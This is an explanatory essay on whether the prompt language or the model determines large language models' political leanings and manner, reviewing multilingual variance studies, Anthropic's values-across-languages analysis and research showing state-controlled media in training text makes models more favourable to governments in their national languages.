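That option works mainly when the model has room to explain. Someone in Jakarta who asks how many countries are in Asia wants a number, a map for a school worksheet has to show Kashmir's border somewhere, and a letter to an official in Taipei needs a country in the address. The model has to pick a position in these cases, and a user who isn't looking for a political statement is unlikely to notice that the answer contains one.

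## Does the language or the model decide the answer?

Studies of whether the prompt language changes a model's answers seem to contradict each other. Piper got nearly the same answers on gender in six languages, whereas Buyl and colleagues found that models described politicians differently depending on the request's language. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024), six models answered a questionnaire on Hofstede's dimensions. Their answers changed little when the prompts were reworded within one language, but notably when the language changed. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2026), Weeber, Ceron and Padó found few differences between languages and many between models.

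If the language determines the answer, someone in Cairo who writes in Arabic can't avoid its effect by switching to another company's model, whereas the choice of company matters more than the choice of language if the model determines it.

### Separating the language from the model

A fully crossed design can separate the two effects, because every model answers in every language on every topic.

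*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) gives a small example of why the combinations matter. It varied the prompt language and the response language separately and counted the words in five models' responses.

| | English response | Norwegian response |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268.2 | 344.6 |

Responses were much longer when the prompt and the response were in the same language. The effect of the prompt language therefore depended on the response language, which statisticians call an interaction. The overall averages hide this because they are so similar, at 316 words for English prompts and 306 for Norwegian prompts. A researcher who used only English prompts would have concluded that models write half as much in Norwegian as in English.

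With models, languages and topics, there are more such combinations. Each score *y* is then a sum of parts:

$$y=\mu+M+L+T+ML+MT+LT+MLT+\varepsilon$$

*μ* is the overall average. *M*, *L* and *T* are the separate effects of the model, the language and the topic. *L* would be large if, say, Hindi answers leaned the same way on every topic. *LT* is the interaction of language and topic, which would be large if Hindi answers leaned one way on gender and the other way on crime. The remainder, *ε*, covers differences between texts that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. A variance decomposition estimates how much each term contributes to the spread of the scores.

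### The neutral point

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, applied this design to 11 models from nine developers, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. The languages included Indonesian, Thai and Swahili, and the topics ranged from democracy and gender to public transport. Each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic is a "cell".

In each cell, the model wrote ten short texts arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten neutral ones. On climate change, the position was "environmental policies". One request asked for a news article on mitigation that supported these policies, while the neutral version asked only for an article about them. Each request in a cell was worded differently. The experiment produced about 74,000 texts.

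An embedding model then turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A probe, here a simple statistical classifier, learned from the 20 argued texts to distinguish the language model's case for the position from its case against. The probe estimated the probability *p* that each neutral text belonged with the case for. The text's score was 2*p* − 1, so a probability of 0.7 gave a score of 0.4, and a text exactly between the two sides scored 0. Amayuelas and colleagues repeated this with three embedding models, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. A cell's neutral point is the average score of its ten neutral texts.

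Because each model supplies both poles, the method needs no outside scale of left and right. But the neutral point can move even if the neutral texts don't change. If a model hedges its case against immigration more in Thai than in English, a balanced Thai text will resemble that case more closely, and the probe will place it nearer that side. This is a realistic concern because a model judge found that texts arguing against a position were more hedged than those arguing for it in all 16 languages.

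Three people rated some of the neutral texts in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. Their ratings of individual texts correlated only weakly with the probe's scores (0.34, compared with 0.64 between the two English raters). Averages by topic correlated more strongly, at 0.51 to 0.77, so the probe's scores are more reliable for averages than for individual texts, where they are only rough estimates.

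### What moved the neutral point

The decomposition gave these shares of the total variance:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences within a cell | 88.0% |
| Language and topic combined | 6.4% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
| Model, language and topic combined | 1.1% |
| Language | 1.0% |
| Model and language combined | 0.3% |
| Model and topic combined | 0.1% |
| Model | under 0.1% |

The rows below the first add up to 12%, which Amayuelas and colleagues call the systematic variance. Language, alone or combined with topic, makes up 62% of it. Topic alone makes up 26%, and the four terms that involve the model make up 12%. Most of that last share also involves language, since the model alone and the model combined with topic account for less than 1% of the systematic variance.

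The language effect is about five times the model effect, but it accounts for 7.4% of the total variance. Most of the spread is among the ten neutral texts within each cell. The researchers attribute this spread to the wording of the requests. Random sampling is not the cause, because the spread was almost the same when they regenerated the texts at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness. Wording probably explains part of the spread, but at most 45% of it follows the wording consistently across models. The rest must come from how particular models responded to particular requests and from the probe's errors on individual texts. A user who compares one Arabic reply with one English reply therefore learns very little about the two languages.

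The averages show a clearer pattern, in which no language leaned the same way on every topic. The figures below compare each language with the average of all 16 languages on the same topic, and one unit is roughly the standard deviation of the individual texts' scores. On democracy, neutral texts in Arabic leaned towards the case for democratic governance (+0.71) and those in Japanese leaned away from it (−0.96), the widest gap in the study. Indonesian texts leaned towards the case for defence operations (+0.60) but away from the case for environmental policies (−0.54). English texts leaned towards the case for democratic governance (+0.52) but away from the case for medical services (−0.70). An adjustment that corrected the lean in Indonesian on one topic could therefore make it worse on another.

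The pattern was also much the same in all eleven models. On average, each model's pattern had a correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other ten, or about 0.9 after correcting for the noise in small samples. Switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Mistral Large or Kimi K2 would not remove the pattern.

### Is the pattern cultural?

Arabic texts leaned slightly further towards the case for gender policies (+0.30) than English texts did (+0.23), while Hindi texts leaned away from it (−0.57). This would surprise many readers, who would expect the neutral point in each language to follow the opinions of its speakers.

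Amayuelas and colleagues tested the idea on 11 topics for which they could find questions in the World Values Survey, weighting each country by its number of native speakers of the language. The neutral point did not correlate significantly with public opinion on any topic, though with only 16 languages, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The researchers also compared the languages with Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations, such as Western, Orthodox and Islamic. Across 330 ways of running the comparison, the match was typically no better than chance. The most similar pair of languages was Spanish and Russian, followed by German and Portuguese.

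The topics give another reason for doubt. The researchers expected language to matter more for value-laden subjects than for technical ones, but found no significant difference. Chinese and Portuguese were 1.2 units apart on public transport, in the same direction in all 11 models. That gap is hard to explain as a clash of values, and it is unclear what a case against "urban mobility" would contain.

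Translation may explain some of this. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the short phrases that make up the requests, and all 11 models received the same translations. An odd word choice in Thai would push every model the same way and look like a genuine effect of the language. An automatic audit gave 88.9% of the phrases its top score, but the human review was unfinished.

One check limits how much word choice could explain. Each request contained one of several interchangeable words, such as "about" or "regarding". Swapping that word moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, which is more than changing the model did (0.085) but less than changing the language did (0.284). However, a second translator might have changed several phrases at once, and nobody has tested the effect of that.

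Even a perfect translation can change a word's connotations. Indonesian *nasionalisme* and German *Nationalismus* are both correct translations of "nationalism", but the Indonesian word recalls the struggle for independence and usually sounds like praise, while the German word usually sounds like criticism. If a model answers a question about nationalism differently in the two languages, the difference could come from what the word means to its speakers rather than from any political lean in the model.

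The same texts also show that how much the model matters depends on what researchers measure. Amayuelas and colleagues had a judge model compare the texts for and against each position and grade whether the tested model had helped both sides equally. The models differed greatly on this measure. Mistral Large helped both sides equally in 98.8% of pairs, and Cohere's Aya Expanse in 69.2%. The topic mattered about as much as the model, and every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. When help was unequal, it favoured the side arguing for the position 11.5 times as often as the side arguing against it. Other judges gave different overall rates but agreed on which side was favoured and which topics were worst.

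### Agreement with a statement

The studies that find uniform answers mostly ask models to agree or disagree with statements. Weeber and colleagues tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. They kept the six models whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. Answers in the other four languages did not differ significantly from answers in English in their overall lean to the left or right, although opinion surveys show that the public's average position varies considerably between European countries. Answers in German, Spanish and Italian did favour environmental protection more than answers in English.

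A model could still give identical answers by coincidence, if it had learned separate but similar opinions in each language. To test this, the team trained two small models further, using only statements from English-language party manifestos, to make one version of each more left-wing and another more right-wing. The answers moved by almost the same amount in all five languages. At least in these small models, the answers in different languages seem to come from one shared set of opinions.

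Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, found that whether the language or the model decides the answer depends on the question. They used 24 items from the European Values Study in eight European languages, all with human translations. To avoid mistaking the effects of format for opinions, they asked each question in 5,760 versions, changing the language, the order of the options, the labels and the last character of the prompt. Only seven of more than thirty models were consistent enough for the full set.

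They then calculated how much knowing the language helps to predict a model's response, a quantity called mutual information:

$$I(R;L)=H(R)-H(R\mid L)$$

*H(R)* is the uncertainty about the response, in bits, and *H(R | L)* is the uncertainty that remains once the language is known. If a model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, the two responses are equally likely when the language is unknown, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the language removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit. If the model agreed in all eight languages, the mutual information would be zero.

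| Statement | Average mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|
| Employers should prefer men when jobs are scarce | 0.12 |
| Taxes should help to prevent pollution | 0.14 |
| Same-sex couples are equally good parents | 0.15 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 |
| Work should come before leisure | 0.39 |
| Adult children have a duty to care for ill parents | 0.43 |
| People need a job to develop their talents | 0.56 |

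Every model's most frequent answer in every language was to disagree with preferring men for jobs. On caring for parents, Llama 3.1 70B agreed in all eight languages, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B agreed in three and disagreed in five. Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training against harmful content makes answers on discrimination and the environment uniform but doesn't affect answers on work and family. They did not test this, but it fits Piper's uniform answers on gender. A test mainly about discrimination would miss family duty, where the language made more difference. All seven models are from 2024, and the study included no Asian or African language, so it can't show how models answer such questions in Indonesian.

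Language can also change the strength of a model's political leaning without changing its direction. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. In all six languages, the models read the sentences more favourably with left-wing and centrist names than with right-wing and far-right ones. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Larger models had stronger leanings, but their answers varied less between languages.

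### Warmth in Hindi, rigour in Russian

In most everyday requests, users don't ask a model to agree with anything. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample was split equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai.

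The researchers started from 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had drawn from earlier conversations. In that study, a value is any normative consideration that a reply states or demonstrates, so brevity counts as well as honesty. Anthropic grouped these into 339 broader values, and Claude marked each of these as present or absent in every conversation.

Some values tend to appear together. Replies that Claude labelled "warm" were often also "encouraging" and less often "rigorous", so a single number between warmth and rigour can summarise several labels. The researchers used a statistical method to find four such axes:

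- deference (accommodating what the user wants) or caution (guarding against harm)
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour (being open about uncertainty) or execution (delivering a polished result)

Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used polite language and humour and affirmed people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English, most candid in Dutch and most focused on execution in Indonesian.

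The models also differed. Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.14 towards deference. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. The study can't show whether language matters more than which company made the model, because all three models came from Anthropic.

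These axes mostly describe a model's manner, and "deference" here means deference to the user, not to parents or the state. Manner can still affect what a user learns. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is.

### What the controls leave open

Hindi speakers might ask for encouragement more often than Russian speakers, which would make Claude look warmer in Hindi even if it treated both groups the same. The researchers therefore adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes capture about 15% of the variation left after these adjustments, so conversations differ in many ways that the axes don't describe.

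The controls account only for differences that the labels record. Two people who ask for career advice fall under the same task and topic even if one is a nervous student and the other a manager with a finished plan. If a larger share of Hindi users are students, some of the warmth may be a response to students rather than to the language. Anthropic acknowledges that age, profession and region might also influence the replies. Amayuelas and colleagues avoided this problem by sending the same requests in every language, but the requests were artificial and few people would type them.

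The labels may also be inconsistent across languages. According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, assigned them. It might label an ordinary courtesy as warmth in Hindi but not in English. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages and could not rule out some remaining bias. Such bias is plausible. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested models that grade text in 23 languages and found that the language explained roughly 1% to 7% of the variation in their scores, beyond what the text's predictability explained. An effect that small could still matter here, because differences in average warmth between languages may also be small.

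### How all the results can be true

A model's agreement, neutral point and manner can change independently between languages. Suppose a model disagrees in both English and Hindi that employers should prefer men. Its neutral article about gender policies may still give more space to objections in Hindi than in English. When a user shows it a draft speech on the subject, it may praise the draft when replying in Hindi but correct the figures when replying in English. Piper's questions would not detect either difference. Measuring the neutral point would detect the difference between the articles, and Anthropic's axes would detect the difference between the comments on the speech.

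The result depends on the subject as well as the measure. Agreement itself shifted with the language when Guey and colleagues asked about disputes between the United States and China, and when Labat and colleagues asked about work and family, but it stayed nearly constant on equality between men and women. A finding that values are stable across languages may therefore hold only for the values tested.

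Shares of variance also depend on which models and languages the researchers include. Weeber and colleagues compared five European languages and a varied set of models, including GPT-3.5 and one with about three billion parameters, which favours finding differences between models. Amayuelas and colleagues were more likely to find differences between languages, because they compared languages from nine families and mostly used commercial assistants that were current in early 2026. Their topics were also general, and a question about Taiwan would probably have separated the two Chinese models from the rest. The shares can also differ on tests of ability. *DEPART* (2026) attributes 66.7% of the variance in scores on language-understanding tests to the model, since some models are better than others.

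How a model reasons before answering may matter too. Piper noticed that Claude reasoned in English before replying in the user's language, and suggested that this could explain the uniform answers. Amayuelas and colleagues turned such reasoning off wherever they could. Repeating their requests with it on would show whether reasoning reduces the differences between languages, or only makes the stated opinions match while the neutral articles still differ.

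## How state-controlled media shapes answers in a country's language

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that American models may not be entirely immune from Beijing's influence, although regulators and researchers have warned mainly about the censorship that Chinese law requires in Chinese models. No law obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to describe the Chinese government favorably, but Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, argue that the influence comes through pretraining, because the text that models learn from includes government-controlled news.

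Their paper, published in *Nature* in May 2026, links six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. Its central term is state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, including when others republish it. The researchers avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it to discredit media they oppose.

### From government scripts to training text

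Waight and colleagues first looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, an open training set drawn from web crawls. They compared it with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries approved news and teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They counted two documents as a match if the pair shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying. One human checker saw copying in 86% of the pairs just above the cut-off, and another in 95%.

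About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated text. The rate was about the same for pages that mentioned football or the weather, but between 3% and 24% for pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions. State-coordinated text was about 12 times as common as text copied from Wikipedia when the team searched for both in the same way. The paper also reports 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but that comparison is less fair because it counts copies of state-coordinated text on any website but only Wikipedia's own pages.

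Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a site for reading fiction and the websites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only some passages with an official article, and the researchers think this is usually because standard official wording has spread across the Chinese web. A developer who blocked every state news site would therefore still collect most of the matching documents.

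CulturaX is public, but commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the second study tested whether five GPT and Claude models had memorised state-coordinated text. The team picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of that text, including party slogans, and gave each model the first ten words of each. A phrase counted as memorised if the model's ending nearly matched the real one. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They did at least as well on these as on 1,000 phrases typical of other Chinese web text, such as the disclaimers that news portals attach to articles.

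The official phrases were formulaic, but they were less predictable than the ordinary ones. In a sample of Chinese web text, about 6% of the official openings had only one continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. So the models had probably seen the official phrases in training, rather than guessing them from the wording. This doesn't show that the models had learned to agree with the phrases, since a model could also learn a slogan from an article that criticises it.

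### Adding scripted news to a small model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
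- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without the pages that resembled state-coordinated text

The team trained each version on up to 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then gave every copy and the original model the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If training on the documents had made no difference, each copy's answers would have been chosen about half the time.

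After 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. These percentages show how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so the paper also gives examples. These are the answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after the full 64,000 documents, translated from Chinese and shortened:

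| Extra training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, the political system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy that fully reflects "people's democracy" |

Not every question produced such a clear order. Asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the original model already said they were, to a certain extent. The versions trained on scripted news and on ordinary web pages both called them fair and just, and the web-page version also described China as having a multi-party system. The version trained on unscripted news was the most critical and mentioned that candidates need government approval.

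The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the language of the training text. It was progressively weaker in traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share fewer and fewer written units with simplified Chinese. English answers also became more favourable, but by less. In contrast, when Weeber and colleagues trained small models on English party manifestos, the answers moved almost equally in five European languages. The writing system may explain the difference, since those five languages share an alphabet and many word fragments, while Chinese and English share very few. Because the effect spreads to traditional characters, a user in Taipei could get answers influenced by a government that doesn't rule Taiwan.

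### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, which was preregistered, Waight and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5. They asked each question in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language it came from.

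For questions about China, they chose the answer that came from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Those other questions covered Russia and North Korea as well as Britain, Germany and the United States, and the results varied somewhat among them. In a larger comparison that used a model as the judge, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while the results for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. This may be because Chinese state media often defends friendly governments.

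In the larger comparison, more capable models were no less affected by the language of the question. The judge preferred the Chinese answer about China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the newer GPT-4o, compared with 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus.

Researchers had written all these questions, and few people ask a chatbot whether an institution is a "rubber stamp". The fifth study therefore used 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. A reviewer objected that these users might be unusual, so the team added 130 questions from Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

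The team also estimated that 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations concerned Chinese politics, which gives a rough idea of how often the issue arises. In a hand-coded sample of 98 such conversations, 46 asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and only 29 asked a question. A student who requests an essay on the significance of "Chinese-style modernization" has already adopted an official phrase, and may want the official view as well. The model's influence is easier to see when someone asks for its assessment of a former premier, since the question doesn't suggest an answer.

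### Countries with a language mostly to themselves

The sixth study extended the test to countries that are home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. This condition matters because governments can usually control only the media in their own country. Spanish text about Venezuela's government comes from Madrid, Bogotá and Miami as well as Caracas, so censorship in Caracas removes only part of the criticism. Few places outside Turkmenistan produce Turkmen text about its government. Without the condition, Waight and colleagues would also have struggled to decide which government's media to measure.

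They found 37 countries, from Sweden to Turkmenistan, that met the condition and whose languages the models handled well enough. They asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the answers with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language than in English. For countries with the freest press, Claude's answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models' answers were sometimes less favourable in the national language.

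Indonesia is among the 37, in the second-lowest of the index's five categories. The pattern suggests that someone in Jakarta who asks about Indonesia's courts may get a somewhat more favorable description in Indonesian than in English. Some other cases fit the theory less well. South Africa, for example, is represented by Afrikaans, which is the first language of only a minority of South Africans. The index covers economic pressure on the press and the safety of journalists as well as state control, so a country can score badly without its government scripting any news.

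Because all 37 countries meet the 70% condition, the study can't show whether the condition makes a difference. The researchers tested that separately with childhood vaccine schedules, which are official and repetitive but have little to do with propaganda. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age a child should receive each dose. The most common answer in every language was the American schedule. When the local schedule for a dose differed from the American one, GPT-4o had an estimated 8% chance of giving the local answer if 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and a 16.8% chance if 98% did. A health ministry's text can therefore influence a model in the same way as a state newspaper's, although most answers for these doses were still wrong for the country.

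### The rerun on 2026 models

The models in the *Nature* paper were old by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the main tests on current ones. Their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, presents results for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and again finds that answers in the national language are more favourable where the media are less open. The correlation between press freedom and this difference was −0.89, which is strong but doesn't measure how much the difference changes with press freedom. Every current model they tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

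The newer models completed far more of the official Chinese phrases than the old ones, but some of that increase may come from a change in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the team gave the new models different instructions and allowed them longer replies, but reused the old models' original completions. Comparing official and ordinary phrases within each model avoids this problem, and the models still completed the official phrases at least as well as the ordinary ones.

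### The argument and the objections to it

The researchers' case has four premises:

1. A government that controls its media supplies or filters much of the text about itself in the national language. CulturaX shows this for China, while the other countries' press-freedom scores are only an indirect sign of it.
2. Commercial models learn from this text. The memorised phrases are good evidence for Chinese, but the team did no such test for the other languages.
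3. Learning from it makes a model's answers more favourable to the government, mainly in that language. The Llama experiment shows this directly, in a small model.
4. Commercial models' answers differ between languages as the first three premises predict. The comparisons in studies four to six support this, as does the rerun.

Waight and colleagues conclude that state control of the media best explains all the results together. That conclusion depends on how well several other explanations would fit.

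The most serious alternative explanation is that national sentiment leads people to write more warmly about their country in their own language, whatever their government does. The Llama experiment partly supports this, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable. The researchers reply that scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar topics, so the government's wording has an effect of its own. They can also point to the freest countries, where answers in the local language are no more favourable than answers in English, even though patriotic people write in that language too.

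National sentiment could still differ between free and unfree countries for other reasons. The six countries in the freest category are all in northern Europe, and the ten in the two least free categories are all in Asia, if Türkiye counts as Asian. They differ in income, religion and national pride as well as in press freedom, and the paper's listed checks do not adjust for these differences. Comparing answers about members of the government with answers about opposition figures would be a sharper test, because state media would favour a president over the president's rivals, whereas patriotism would not obviously do so. The questions about leaders covered both groups, but the paper reports them together. Together, they produced much smaller differences than the other questions, especially for Claude, which the researchers attribute to its reluctance to judge political figures.

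If English-language text is unusually harsh about unfree governments, answers in Vietnamese would look favourable by comparison even if Vietnamese text were neutral. The researchers repeated the test on 30% of the questions with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The pattern held in every case except Claude Sonnet compared with Chinese, so it does not depend on English alone. But comparing two languages can't show which answer is more accurate, and for some questions the more favourable answer may be the fairer one.

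Most of the comparisons were made by model judges, which may be biased. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models. For China, human checks support the judges' choices. The human assistants reached a similar result for GPT-3.5, and correcting the judge's choices with human labels hardly changed the estimates. GPT-4o also gave similar ratings when it judged Claude's answers. For the 37 countries, however, the paper reports no human ratings of answers in languages such as Tajik or Turkmen. Claude's results there were somewhat weaker when the judge read both answers in the national language instead of English. The judges also had to choose the answer more favourable to the country, which may not be the one more favourable to its government.

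Finally, Llama 2 is a poor substitute for a commercial model. One reviewer pointed out that companies train on huge collections that mix official text with neutral and critical writing, so results from a small model trained mostly on state news are weak evidence about commercial ones. The researchers agree that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. It probably exaggerates the effect, because the text a model is trained on last affects it most. They got the same overall result with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. More post-training in a country's own language might therefore weaken the influence of its state media. The same reviewer found the results unsurprising, since models reflect their training data. The researchers replied that post-training and knowledge shared across languages could have cancelled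 the effect, but evidently did not in the commercial models.

These objections are weaker against the Chinese results than against those for the other 37 countries. The Chinese results are hard to explain without state-coordinated text, because the researchers found the text, showed that models had memorised it, and changed a model's answers by adding more of it. For the other countries, they have only a correlation. It fits the Chinese mechanism well, but could partly reflect national pride or differences between regions.

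### When the source disappears

Someone who reads an editorial in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, knows who published it and can discount it accordingly. A chatbot trained on the same editorial may repeat its claims without naming the newspaper. Waight and colleagues call this laundering, because it "severs information and opinion from their source". The answer looks to the user like a neutral summary, and the model can't identify where the view came from, because training doesn't record what the model learned from each document.

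Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, goes further and tells readers to expect chatbots to "parrot propaganda, perhaps imperceptibly". The evidence supports a more modest claim, because the studies measured which of two answers was more favourable, not how many answers repeated official claims. They also didn't test whether people trust a claim more when it comes from a chatbot than from a state newspaper. The researchers cite other work showing that chatbots can persuade people, which makes the worry reasonable but doesn't settle the question.

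State media can also reach users through web search. The think tank FDD (2026) points out that chatbots often link to state media because it is free to read, while many Western newspapers charge for access and block AI companies' crawlers. A user who sees a link to a state news agency can at least check who wrote the article.

State-controlled media can shape a model's answers even if no government intends it to. According to Good Authority, the researchers have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but they expect governments to try. The easiest targets would probably be languages with little text online and most of their speakers in one country, because a government there has to publish much less to supply a large share of a model's training text in that language.

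### Why this is not a general cultural pattern

These results are consistent with the 16-language study by Amayuelas and colleagues, which found large language effects that followed no cultural grouping, because state media should not make languages resemble each other. If the Vietnamese press praises Vietnam's government and the Turkish press praises Türkiye's, a model's answers will favour a different government in each language. This praise would not give Vietnamese and Turkish texts a common position on immigration or public transport, the kind of general topic the study used.

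A check by Waight and colleagues supports this reading. When they asked about the United States in the languages of the 37 countries, the link with press freedom generally disappeared, so the link is not just a result of models giving more favourable answers about any government in some languages. When they asked about China, answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable than in English, possibly because those countries' media treat China as a friend. In the Llama experiment, too, similarity in writing systems mattered more than similarity in politics. Training on Chinese scripted news changed the model's answers more in Japanese than in Vietnamese, although Vietnam has a ruling communist party and Japan has a much freer press.

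## English text, developers' choices and state rules as sources of assumptions

State-controlled media can explain why a model describes a government more favourably in that country's language than in English, but some answers need another explanation. ChatGPT gave the parent of a gay son much the same advice in six languages, and a Chinese model may refuse to discuss a dissident even when the user writes in English. Such answers may come from the predominance of English in pretraining, from developers' choices in post-training, or from rules that governments impose on developers.

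### How a model can work through English

A model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and passes them through dozens of layers that each revise them. After the last layer, it multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed table of numbers, *U*, which gives a score to every word or word fragment it could write next. Researchers can apply the same conversion early, at any layer *ℓ*, to see which word the model is closest to at that point:

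$$\text{scores}_\ell = U\,h_\ell$$

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied this technique, known as the logit lens, to four open models writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the middle layers decoded to "water", "lake" and "sun" before the last layers produced the French words. Grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not appear in English first.

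The researchers then had each model generate 720 sentences and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared inside the model before it produced the word. The Mandarin figures are the clearest, because Dutch and English share some spellings, such as "water". The English word appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. Gemma's developers trained it mainly on English, and Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages. This fits the idea that English-heavy training causes models to go through English, but the models also differ in other ways.

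The logit lens alone can't show that the model works in English. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues studied predictions of a single word fragment, and Schut and colleagues read that work as evidence that models use concepts belonging to no particular language. The word nearest to such a concept might still be English because English dominated the training.

A second experiment tested this by changing the hidden states. Subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" gives a direction, *v*, and adding a multiple of it pushes the model's output towards love:

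$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \gamma v$$

Directions computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. If concepts were independent of language, a direction computed from French sentences should work as well as one computed from English sentences.

These results concern vocabulary and don't directly show an effect on values. Such an effect could arise through words that have no close English equivalent. If a model represents the Indonesian *malu* as something near "shame", its advice may draw on what English text says about shame. That would fit Barkin's finding that models defined *malu* correctly but treated it as a private emotion when giving advice. But Schut and colleagues tested neither such words nor advice, and a model could represent *ibu* as "mother" and still have learned what Indonesian families expect of mothers.

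Larger models may also depend less on English. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that large models devote more neurons to single languages and process each language more separately, which would make their answers less consistent between languages. If that is right, English assumptions should spread less to other languages as models grow, but answers in each language would depend more on text in that language, including any state-controlled news.

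English can also enter through the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, as Piper noticed with Claude. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the language of that reasoning by translating "Okay, the user is asking" into another language and inserting it at the start, so that the model continues in that language. The same method would allow a direct test of values. A researcher could ask in Indonesian whether the daughter in Yogyakarta should take the job in Jakarta, have the model reason once in English and once in Indonesian, and compare the advice.

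### Web text and accuracy about national values

If the amount of text in a language matters, models should reflect a society's values better when its language has more text online. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, tested this with 94 questions from the World Values Survey and 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Kenya and Swahili. They put each question to the model in the local language, told it to answer as a citizen of that country, and averaged three runs. An answer counted as an error if it missed the survey average by half or more:

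$$\frac{|\text{model}-\text{survey}|}{\text{survey}}\ge 0.5$$

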